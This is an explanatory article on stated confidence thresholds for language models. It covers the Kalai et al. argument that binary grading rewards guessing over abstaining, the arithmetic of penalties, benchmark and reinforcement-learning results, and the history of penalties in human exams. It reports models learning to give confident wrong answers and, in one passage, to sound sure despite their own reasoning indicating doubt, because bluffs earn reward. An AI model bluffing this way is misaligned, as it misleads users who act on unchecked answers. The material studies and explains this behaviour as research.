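# Stated confidence thresholds in prompts and benchmarks for language models

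## What problem are stated confidence thresholds meant to solve?

A stated confidence threshold is an instruction that tells a language model to answer a question only if its chance of being right exceeds a given figure, such as 75%, and otherwise to reply that it does not know. The prompt includes this instruction and the number of points deducted for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, proposed adding such thresholds to the standard tests of language models as a remedy for hallucination.

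OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that announced the paper, defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. Plausible errors do harm because readers can't spot them as easily as gibberish. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it replied with nothing but a date: 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Researchers often count every wrong answer on tests of short factual questions as a hallucination, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does.

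Newer models still hallucinate, though less than older ones. On *HalluHard* (2026), a test built from long conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% without web search and 38.2% with it. The test is deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often the model hallucinates in everyday use.

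A model can avoid a hallucination by abstaining, or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. They trace hallucinations to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Thresholds address why confident guesses survive the later training that is supposed to remove them.

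### Two models with the same knowledge

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

They describe two hypothetical models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it never signals uncertainty and always guesses when unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models take a 100-question test and have the right answer to 60 questions. On each of the other 40, their best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. Model A declines to answer those 40, while Model B guesses and gets about 10 right.

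| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Score under binary grading | 60 | 70 |

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A leaderboard that shows only the bottom row ranks Model B first, and readers can't tell from the score of 70 whether the missing 30 points were blanks or fabricated answers.

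Model B does supply ten more correct answers, though, and a user who can check each answer in a few seconds might reasonably prefer it. Binary grading suits that user, for whom a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, but it doesn't suit someone who will act on a drug dose or cite a court case without checking.

### Why a guess beats a blank

OpenAI's post gives a simple example. A model that does not know a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it guesses "September 10", but is certain to earn nothing if it says "I don't know". Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will tend to score higher than one that admits it does not know.

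Kalai and colleagues state the general result as their Observation 1. If a test-taker knows that the grading is binary but does not have the answer key, abstaining is never among its best responses, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answer keys.

Every possible answer key awards the point to at least one response that is not an abstention. The probabilities that each plausible response is right therefore add up to at least 1, even if the test-taker has no idea which one is right. Because the list of plausible responses is finite, at least one of them must have a probability q above zero. Its expected score is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is higher, however small q is, than the 0 an abstention scores under every possible key.

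Kalai and colleagues call this proof trivial, but it is useful because it assumes so little. It doesn't depend on the model's size or how the model works. Adding a search engine doesn't change the conclusion, because whenever the search fails to find a reliable answer, the model must again choose between q for guessing and zero for abstaining. A more accurate model faces this choice less often, but guessing still has the higher expected score each time. The incentive also favors precise guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a student who bluffs "September 30" on an exam when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

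It assumes that every question has a right answer other than "I don't know". Some tests deliberately include questions that violate this assumption. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, asks who probably planted a bomb when the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that one can't tell.

Observation 1 also describes the best policy for someone who wants points, but a language model does not collect points for itself. Scores affect its behavior through its developers. If they compare versions of a model by accuracy on leading benchmarks and keep the best-scoring one, they will tend to keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues write that models are therefore always in "test-taking" mode, whereas people also learn the consequences of confident mistakes outside school.

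### Real models on one test

OpenAI illustrated the argument with SimpleQA, a test introduced the year before in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and each has a single answer. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so wrong answers and abstentions are counted separately.

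The line between incorrect and not attempted is partly the grader's choice. Under Wei and colleagues' rules, a response that names a right and a wrong footballer is incorrect, even if it adds "I am not totally sure." A later test from the firm Artificial Analysis, described in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), is more lenient. In one of its grading examples, a response that admits ignorance and then offers two possible names counts as not attempted.

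The SimpleQA figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the GPT-5 models, which had no web access for this test. OpenAI's post singled out the first two models. For the other two, the share declined is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers. Selective accuracy is calculated from the other columns for all four models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
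| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Out of every hundred questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model did and got two more right.

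This is close to the case of Model A and Model B, except that the two mini models differ in more than their willingness to guess. The figures also do not show how many questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have got right if it had been made to answer them all. The big change in abstention that OpenAI advertised is in the small model. The larger gpt-5-thinking declined only about one question in twenty and gave wrong answers to 40% of all questions, not far below o3's error rate.

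Wei and colleagues had already found a similar reversal between two companies' models in 2024. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o had the higher overall accuracy, but Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the question writers kept only questions that an OpenAI model had answered incorrectly at least once.

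Recording abstentions separately does not by itself remove the reward for guessing. Wei and colleagues scored each model with an F-score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy over all questions and its selective accuracy. For a model that answers a of N questions and gets c right, this is 2c/(N + a). One more answer therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues pointed out this weakness, crediting Kalai, and named a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a way to avoid it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, still kept the F-score.

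Accuracy and restraint still come apart in the models of late 2026. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. (Artificial Analysis computes that rate over the questions a model failed to get right, whereas OpenAI computes it over all questions, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.)

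### The same incentive in training

Training can also create the incentive to guess. Developers now teach models to reason largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is binary, as in benchmark grading, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as real knowledge, and an abstention the same reward as an error.

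The effect appears in GRPO, a widely used training method that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An "I don't know" scores 0, and the average of a set of zeros and ones is never below 0, so abstaining can never score above average. If at least one response in the group is right, training makes abstentions less likely. If none is right, all the responses score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Training makes wrong answers less likely in the same way, but the general habit of answering also produces the right answers, which training reinforces.

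*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the result on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It compared models that were only instructed to abstain when uncertain with the same models after training on right-or-wrong rewards. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from declining 32.5% of the questions to declining none. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B also stopped abstaining, but its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. It had declined only 6% of the questions before training, and its right answers rose by more than its abstentions fell. In these experiments, then, this kind of reward consistently eliminated abstention, but it could either raise or lower the total number of errors.

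Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same loss of caution on questions that have no answer, such as math problems with a key fact removed. After standard training on solvable problems, four small models refused between 0% and 16% of such questions across three test sets. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Compared with standard training, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on their own test set from 2% to 90% and lowered its accuracy on grade-school math from 90% to 85%. Recognizing that a question is unanswerable is a different skill from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer, but in both cases the model had stopped declining to answer when training gave no reward for declining.

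Damani and colleagues studied confidence rather than refusals, training Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on questions that require combining several passages of text. On six datasets outside its training, the model's accuracy barely changed, but the average gap between its expressed confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46. The gap shrank on the training task. OpenAI describes a related risk in the GPT-5 system card. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound sure even when its own reasoning indicates doubt, because a successful bluff earns a high reward.

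*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models learn in training to answer or abstain according to which earns more reward. In one experiment, a small model that got about 70% of grade-school math problems right received a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a different reward for a correct answer. As long as answering earned more on average than abstaining, the model never ended up abstaining on most problems. When the researchers made the reward for abstaining large enough by comparison, it ended up answering at most a fifth of them. Right-or-wrong grading gives no reward for "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right is worth more.

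## What does the 2025 proposal ask for, and why does the arithmetic work?

Kalai and colleagues propose removing the reward for guessing by adding a short statement to each question, either in the prompt or in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. The statement begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A real test would replace t, the confidence threshold, with a number.

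The suggested thresholds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the scoring is ordinary binary grading. The proposed instruction for that case is to make a best guess even if unsure, as if taking an exam.

The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. It should be 3, since 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a benchmark copies the 2, its scoring will conflict with its instruction, because answering will raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two in three. A model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain according to the instruction, but it would gain 0.1 points on average by answering.

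### Where the penalty comes from

Let q be the probability that the model's answer to a given question is right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability q and loses t/(1 − t) points with probability 1 − q. On average it earns

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The right-hand side comes from putting both terms over 1 − t. The numerator is then q(1 − t) − t(1 − q), which simplifies to q − t because the two qt terms cancel. Since 1 − t is positive for every threshold below 1, the result is positive exactly when q is above t. Abstaining always earns 0, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when q is above t and abstaining when q is below it. When q equals t, both choices have the same expected score.

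The penalty is the threshold written as odds. A model that is right 75% of the time gets three answers right for every one it gets wrong, so it breaks even with a 3-point penalty. At 90%, the ratio is nine to one, so the penalty is 9 points. The penalty rises to 99 points at t = 0.99, and no finite penalty corresponds to t = 1.

Conversely, a penalty of λ points implies a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), so any test that deducts a fixed amount for errors has a threshold, even if it is never stated. Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty for SimpleQA, to be applied to the results rather than stated in the prompt. They noted that with a penalty of 9, a model's total is positive only if at least 90% of its attempted answers are right. None of the eight models they tested came close to 90%.

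A far smaller penalty would have reversed the ranking of OpenAI's two small models on that test. In the figures that Kalai and colleagues quoted, o4-mini had two more right answers per hundred questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones. So gpt-5-thinking-mini moves ahead once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 4%. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both would have scored higher by answering nothing, though a model that knew about the penalty might have declined more often.

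### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40 of them its answer has a 95% chance of being right, on 30 a 60% chance, and on the other 30 a 20% chance. If it answers everything, on average it will get 38 + 18 + 6 = 62 right and 38 wrong. The table gives its expected score under four ways of deciding which questions to answer. The first three ignore the threshold.

| What the model answers | t = 0 (penalty 0) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
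| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 questions | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Always the 70 it is likeliest to get right | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
| Always the 40 it is likeliest to get right | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Only questions with q above t | 62 | 42 | 32 | 20 |

A model that follows the threshold answers every question at t = 0. At 0.5 it skips the 30 questions it has a 20% chance of getting right, and at 0.75 it also skips the 30 on which it has a 60% chance. It answers the same 40 questions at 0.9, because no question has a q between 0.75 and 0.9. Its score still falls from 32 to 20, because it now loses 9 points for each of the two errors expected among those answers. A lower score at a higher threshold therefore does not mean that a model has become worse.

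The 75% threshold applies to each question separately, not to overall accuracy. The model that always answers gets 56 of 70 questions right, or 80%, but scores only 14 points. It would have scored 32 by answering only the 40 questions it was nearly certain about. Those 40 raise its overall accuracy above 75%, but each of the 30 doubtful answers loses 0.6 points on average.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* defines success as an accuracy of at least t among the questions a model answers. A model that follows the rule perfectly will meet this standard in expectation, because every answer it gives has a q above t. A model can also meet it without following the rule, as the 70-question model does at 0.75.

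Overconfidence can also produce the same 14 points, even when the model follows the instruction. Suppose the model estimates that it has a 95% chance of getting each of the middle 30 questions right, when its real chance is 60%. At t = 0.75 it will answer them, because its estimate is above the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) says that its own version of the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model estimates its chance of success accurately.

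### Partial credit gives the same incentive

A test can also award points for abstaining instead of deducting them for errors, as some human exams do for blanks. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, then an answer with probability q of being correct earns q on average. Answering is therefore again better than abstaining exactly when q is above t.

Multiplying every score on the penalty scale by 1 − t and then adding t gives this scale. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention goes from 0 to t, and a wrong answer goes from −t/(1 − t) to 0. Neither step changes which of two options has the higher expected score, because 1 − t is positive. Terven and colleagues only multiply, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention earns 0.

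Across a whole test, the average score with partial credit equals t + (1 − t) × the average score with penalties, as Moon (2026) gives it in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon takes the partial-credit form from a 2026 version of the proposal and uses "open rubric" for a prompt that states this form.

In the worked example at t = 0.75, following the threshold scores 83 points, with 38 from right answers and 45 from the 60 abstentions. Abstaining on everything scores 75, and answering everything scores 62. On the penalty scale, the three strategies score 32, 0 and −52, so their ranking is the same.

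The two scoring forms can rank models differently, however, when someone averages scores over several thresholds. In the table, one model always answers 40 questions and a bolder one always answers 70. Over the four thresholds, the cautious model averages 31.5 on the penalty scale and the bolder one 10.5. With partial credit, the cautious model averages 70.3 and the bolder one 72.1. Differences on the penalty scale are 1/(1 − t) times as large as with partial credit, which is a factor of ten at t = 0.9, so the highest threshold dominates the average. The two forms are equivalent for deciding whether to answer one question at one threshold, but anyone building a leaderboard that combines thresholds has to choose between them.

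### Why tell the model the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination researchers have already studied penalties for errors, and they describe their proposal as two variations on that work. The first is to state the threshold in the instructions, which earlier tests mostly did not do. They name one exception, a 2025 paper by Wu and others that put explicit penalties in its prompts.

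The table shows why stating the threshold helps. Answering all 100 questions is best at t = 0, answering 70 is best at 0.5, and answering 40 is best at 0.75 and 0.9. If the threshold is hidden, a model has to settle on one level of caution, and it loses points whenever the test's threshold calls for a different one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that no single model can be best in general at unstated thresholds unless it is always right. If the prompt gives the threshold, the same model can adjust how many questions it answers and get the best score in every column.

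The 2025 proposal states only that a single model "may" be best across all thresholds, and the caution is justified. A second model that is certain of 50 answers and has no chance on the other 50 would score 50 at every threshold. The first model, following each threshold perfectly, would beat it 62 to 50 at t = 0 but lose to it at the other three thresholds. Stating the threshold prevents both models from losing points by guessing the wrong level of caution, but different models can still score best at different thresholds because their knowledge differs.

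Kalai and colleagues also give a practical reason for stating the threshold in the instructions. Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does, but that harm varies with the question, the application and the users, and developers would struggle to agree on a hidden penalty. They compare this to students objecting to an unannounced penalty in an exam. If the instructions state the threshold, they argue, the grading is objective even when the number is somewhat arbitrary or random.

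They call the behavior in the table's last row behavioral calibration. Their sentence about it reverses the condition for abstaining. As printed, the best behavior is to say "I don't know" when the probability of being correct is greater than the target, but it should be when the probability is lower.

Testers can check for behavioral calibration by giving a model the same questions at several thresholds and comparing how often it is right and wrong. The model doesn't have to report a probability. Moon gives two conditions that must hold if the model's beliefs don't shift with the threshold. The share of questions it answers can't rise as t rises, and it can't answer a question at a high threshold if it declined that question at a lower one. Passing both checks doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, because a model that declines everything also passes.

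### Why change the main tests?

The second variation is to put thresholds into the benchmarks that developers already use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems and marks each patch as a pass or a fail. Most earlier researchers had built separate tests for hallucination, with penalties the model could not see. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues say that penalizing errors is "not new" and that adding a few such tests on the side is not enough.

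The same 100 questions illustrate this concern. Suppose a developer averages scores from ten such tests, nine with binary grading and one with a hidden threshold of 0.75. A model that answers everything averages 50.6, while a model that always answers only the 40 safest questions averages 37.4. A developer who goes by the average will therefore keep the model that answers everything.

If the tenth test states its threshold, a model can do better than either by guessing on the nine binary tests and holding back on the tenth, which gives it an average of 59. It would be no more careful on the other nine, because a stated threshold gives a reason for caution only in the tests that include one. The first variation that Kalai and colleagues propose would therefore have little effect without the second, which is more a request to the people who run benchmarks than a technical idea.

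The 2025 paper acknowledges that its scheme is crude. It replaces two categories with three, "right", "wrong" and "I don't know", which still don't capture the size of an error or the degree of doubt. A date that is off by a day gets the same penalty as one off by a century. The paper defends the scheme as a practical compromise because three categories at least let the model decline to answer.

### The older rule for rejecting uncertain cases

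The decision rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of printed characters, some of them blurred by worn type or noise, as a statistical decision problem. The designer assigns a loss to each possible outcome and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss, or for the one with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for rejecting a case and derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

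Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) describe Chow's rule in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. The system calculates the probability that an item belongs to each possible class, such as each letter of the alphabet. If the highest probability is below a threshold T, the system rejects the item, typically so that a person can deal with it. Otherwise it picks the class with the highest probability. That probability is the chance that the choice is right, so for any given number of rejections, the rule rejects the cases most likely to be wrong.

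Another version assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and c to a rejection. The system should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the threshold is 0.8. Subtracting each loss from 1 gives scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 1 − c for a rejection. This is the partial-credit rule with t = 1 − c, so the 2025 proposal uses the same arithmetic as Chow's.

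In Chow's setting, the designer sets T and the system checks a computed probability against it, whereas in the 2025 proposal a language model reads t in its prompt and has to weigh its own chance of being right, without necessarily writing down a number. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field that grew out of Chow's work, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish systems in which a separate component does the rejecting from systems in which one model both predicts and rejects. They note that when one model does both, as in the 2025 proposal, the effects of prediction and rejection can't be separated. If a language model answers a question it should have declined, we can't tell from its score whether it misjudged q or ignored t.

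Chow's proof also assumes that the system knows the probabilities exactly. Fumera and colleagues showed that when the probabilities are only estimates, a single threshold no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. If the system overestimates its chances of being right on one class and underestimates them on another, it will accept too many items from the first and reject too many from the second, and no single value of T can fix both.

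They tested a separate threshold for each class on radar and optical images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where the task was to distinguish sugar beets, potatoes, carrots, stubble and bare soil. One of their two classifiers was more accurate with separate thresholds at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%, and the other gave similar results. They used the test data to choose the thresholds, which favors the method with more thresholds to adjust, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the same problem applies to language models. A model that is overconfident about dates and underconfident about chemistry will, at a stated threshold of 0.75, answer too many questions about dates and too few about chemistry.

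## How do people respond to exams that penalize wrong answers?

Kalai and colleagues cite human exams as a precedent for announcing the penalty. They name India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC math contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. These exams state the scoring in their instructions, and test-takers often know how confident they need to be before a guess is worthwhile. But the penalties are much milder than those in the 2025 proposal, and examiners mostly chose them for a different purpose.

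### A penalty that cancels blind guessing

The usual aim is to make a blind guess worth nothing on average. On a question with k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. If a right answer earns 1 point, the penalty that brings the average to zero is 1/(k − 1):

1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

The penalty is therefore 1 point on a true-or-false question, 1/3 with four options and 1/4 with five. Testing specialists call this formula scoring, as opposed to number-right scoring, which counts only right answers. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study at a Portuguese medical school, describes formula scoring as a way to remove the noise that random answers add to the results and to encourage students to recognize what they don't know, which is a desirable habit in a future doctor.

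On a question with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. The options' probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/k. A test-taker who picks it never expects to lose points by answering, and expects to gain whenever one option seems more likely than the others. With five options, guessing at random after ruling out one earns 1/16 of a point on average, and guessing after ruling out three earns 3/8.

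In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) used decision theory to conclude that a rational test-taker who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a blank than by answering. Yet exams with this scoring typically come with instructions that discourage guessing, so a student who obeys them can score lower than one who calculates the expected score and answers anyway.

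In the 2025 proposal, the examiner first chooses a threshold and then derives the penalty from it. The threshold can be far above the chance of a lucky guess. At a threshold of 75%, a model that has narrowed a question down to two equally likely answers should decline to answer, whereas a student under formula scoring should always pick one.

Not every exam follows the formula. India's GATE engineering exam, run by IIT Madras in 2027, deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a one-mark multiple-choice question and nothing on other question types. NDTV reported that in 2026 NEET, the entrance exam for Indian medical schools, gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. The AMC 12 gives points for blanks instead of deducting them for wrong answers, according to the AoPS Wiki, a reference site on math contests.

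| Exam | Right | Blank | Wrong | Implied threshold | Chance of a blind guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GATE, one-mark multiple choice | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 25% | 25% |
| NEET | 4 | 0 | −1 | 20% | 25% |
| AMC 12, current | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 25% | 20% |
| AMC 12, 2002–2006 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 42% | 20% |

NEET's penalty is too small to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing. A candidate who guessed on all 180 questions would average 45 of the 720 marks. Only the AMC 12 makes leaving a question blank better than guessing blindly, since a blank earns 1.5 points and a blind guess averages 1.2. Even its strictest version had a confidence threshold below 50%, which is the lowest nonzero threshold that Kalai and colleagues suggest.

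### Do test-takers skip the right questions?

The best experimental evidence comes from Dutch radiology residents. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) divided a true-or-false test into two matched halves of 100 questions, A and B, and randomly assigned 337 residents to two groups. One group took A with a "don't know" option and a 1-point penalty for errors, then B with neither. The other took B with the option and penalty, then A with neither. The researchers told everyone the scoring rules in advance.

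With two options and a 1-point penalty, the threshold is 50%, so a resident could never expect to lose points by answering. Residents still chose "don't know" on 26% of the questions in A and 30% in B, which made almost no difference to their average scores. Those who could choose "don't know" scored 31.5 on A, counting right answers minus wrong ones. The group that had to answer everything got 65.4% of A right, which would have been worth 30.8 under the same penalty. On B, the scores were 34.3 with "don't know" available and 35.0 without it. Residents must have had close to a 50% chance of getting the declined questions right, which suggests that as a group they were good at recognizing what they didn't know.

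The averages hide differences between people. Among residents with the same number-right score and length of training, those who chose "don't know" more often scored lower under the penalty. Use of this option explained 8% of the variation in penalized scores, while knowledge, as measured by the number-right test, explained 27%. Ravesloot and colleagues interpret the 8% as the effect of caution, which a knowledge test isn't supposed to measure. That may overestimate the effect, because a hundred true-or-false answers measure knowledge imprecisely, and some residents who often chose "don't know" may have known less than their number-right score suggested.

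The penalized test also had the advantage of being more reliable. Its reliability averaged 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the number-right test, on a scale where 1 means that the questions rank candidates with perfect consistency. Part of this gain could come from the residents' caution, which may be as consistent from question to question as their knowledge.

Medical students seem to be worse at judging when to skip. *The progress test of medicine* describes a trial in which Dutch students who chose the "question mark" ("don't know") option also marked the answer they thought most likely. They got more questions right when those answers counted, which means they had been holding back partial knowledge. The schools kept the option anyway because they wanted students to learn that they can't know everything.

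The schools later replaced this exam with a computer-adaptive test, which adjusts the difficulty of its questions to each student and has no question mark option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students on both. Among students with the same score on the old exam, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one. In the first year, those who had used the question mark one standard deviation more scored 0.47 standard deviations higher. By the fifth year, the difference had fallen to 0.22.

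This pattern would arise if cautious students had been skipping questions they had a good chance of getting right and learned to do so less over time. Van Wijk and colleagues also found subgroups of fifth-year students in which the relation was reversed, and suggest that some senior students had used the question mark to hide gaps in their knowledge. But they formed the subgroups partly from results on the new test, which can create a reversal by itself, and they did not directly measure students' confidence or attitude to risk.

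### Who leaves questions blank?

Several experiments have tested whether penalties affect men and women differently. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 people in the Boston area practice questions from the SAT II history tests, and some versions penalized wrong answers. Every participant answered every question when there was no penalty. When wrong answers were penalized, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. People with the same knowledge and confidence can therefore respond differently to the same announced penalty.

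The gender gap in blank answers can also appear when a test rewards blanks instead of penalizing errors. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey Biel analyzed about 10,000 math tests in which a wrong answer always scored zero. On half of the questions, a blank earned 1 point. Girls and women left significantly more of these questions blank than boys and men.

Skipping more questions doesn't always lower a student's score. Funk and Perrone, in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in a microeconomics final exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores. Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions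 blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, found a gender gap in skipping only in the quantitative track of Turkey's college admissions test. The evidence that women skip more under some penalties is fairly good, but it doesn't show that penalties generally lower their results.

People's willingness to answer also depends on how examiners describe the scoring rule. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, from Yoella Bereby-Meyer's laboratory, reports three experiments in which people said how certain they would need to be before answering a question in a hypothetical test. The certainty they required changed with how the scoring rule was framed. Deducting points for errors and awarding points for blanks can give someone trying to maximize their score the same incentives, but people may still respond to them differently.

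### Why the College Board dropped its penalties

The College Board, the American nonprofit that runs the AP exams and the SAT, stopped deducting points for wrong answers on AP exams in May 2011. According to its notice to schools, reproduced in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, the AP program had grown and needed more versions of each exam, and counting only right answers made it simpler to keep the versions equally difficult. The notice also says that research supported both scoring methods as valid, and that the change would make the exams neither easier nor harder.

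The College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) announced that the version due in 2016 would not deduct points for wrong answers and would have four options per question instead of five. The College Board wanted to make the test more straightforward, help students use their time efficiently and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to achievement. It also wanted students to give their best answer to every question without fear of a penalty.

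Budescu and Bar-Hillel had recommended number-right scoring two decades earlier on similar grounds. They argued that it is very hard to write good instructions for test-takers who aren't fully rational or who want something other than the highest expected score. Even advising them to answer when they have partial knowledge is problematic, though it generally helps. If only right answers count, the best advice is always to answer every question, no matter how cautious students are or how poorly they judge their chances of being right.

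### Letting students state their confidence

Certainty-based marking lets students choose the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A. R. Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, described the scheme in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*. Students declare a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 with each answer. A right answer earns that number of marks, and a wrong one scores 0, −2 or −6 respectively.

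If q is the chance of being right, the three levels earn q, 4q − 2 and 9q − 6 marks on average. Level 2 earns more than level 1 when q is above 2/3, and level 3 earns more than level 2 when q is above 4/5. *Using certainty-based marking*, the guide to the scheme in Moodle, a widely used online teaching system, shows students these cut-offs as 67% and 80%.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
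| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Students never need to leave a blank, because level 1 carries no penalty. The examiner learns their best answer to every question and roughly how sure they are of it. With a single threshold, the examiner learns only whether their confidence was above or below it.

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports on 17 graded medical exams at University College London that used certainty-based marking, each with more than 300 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) surveyed students at the University of Ljubljana and found that 78% considered it fair and 94% useful, but that they would need more practice before it counted toward a grade.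 *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) found that when a practice test used it, students liked the course more but did no better in the final exam.

Attitudes to risk still matter under this scheme. Van Wijk and colleagues cite evidence that risk-averse students tend to understate their certainty when they are very likely to be right. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people were paid for their performance and could spread their answer across the options according to how sure they were. Women outscored men, so letting people express doubt doesn't necessarily put women at a disadvantage.

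### From exam candidates to language models

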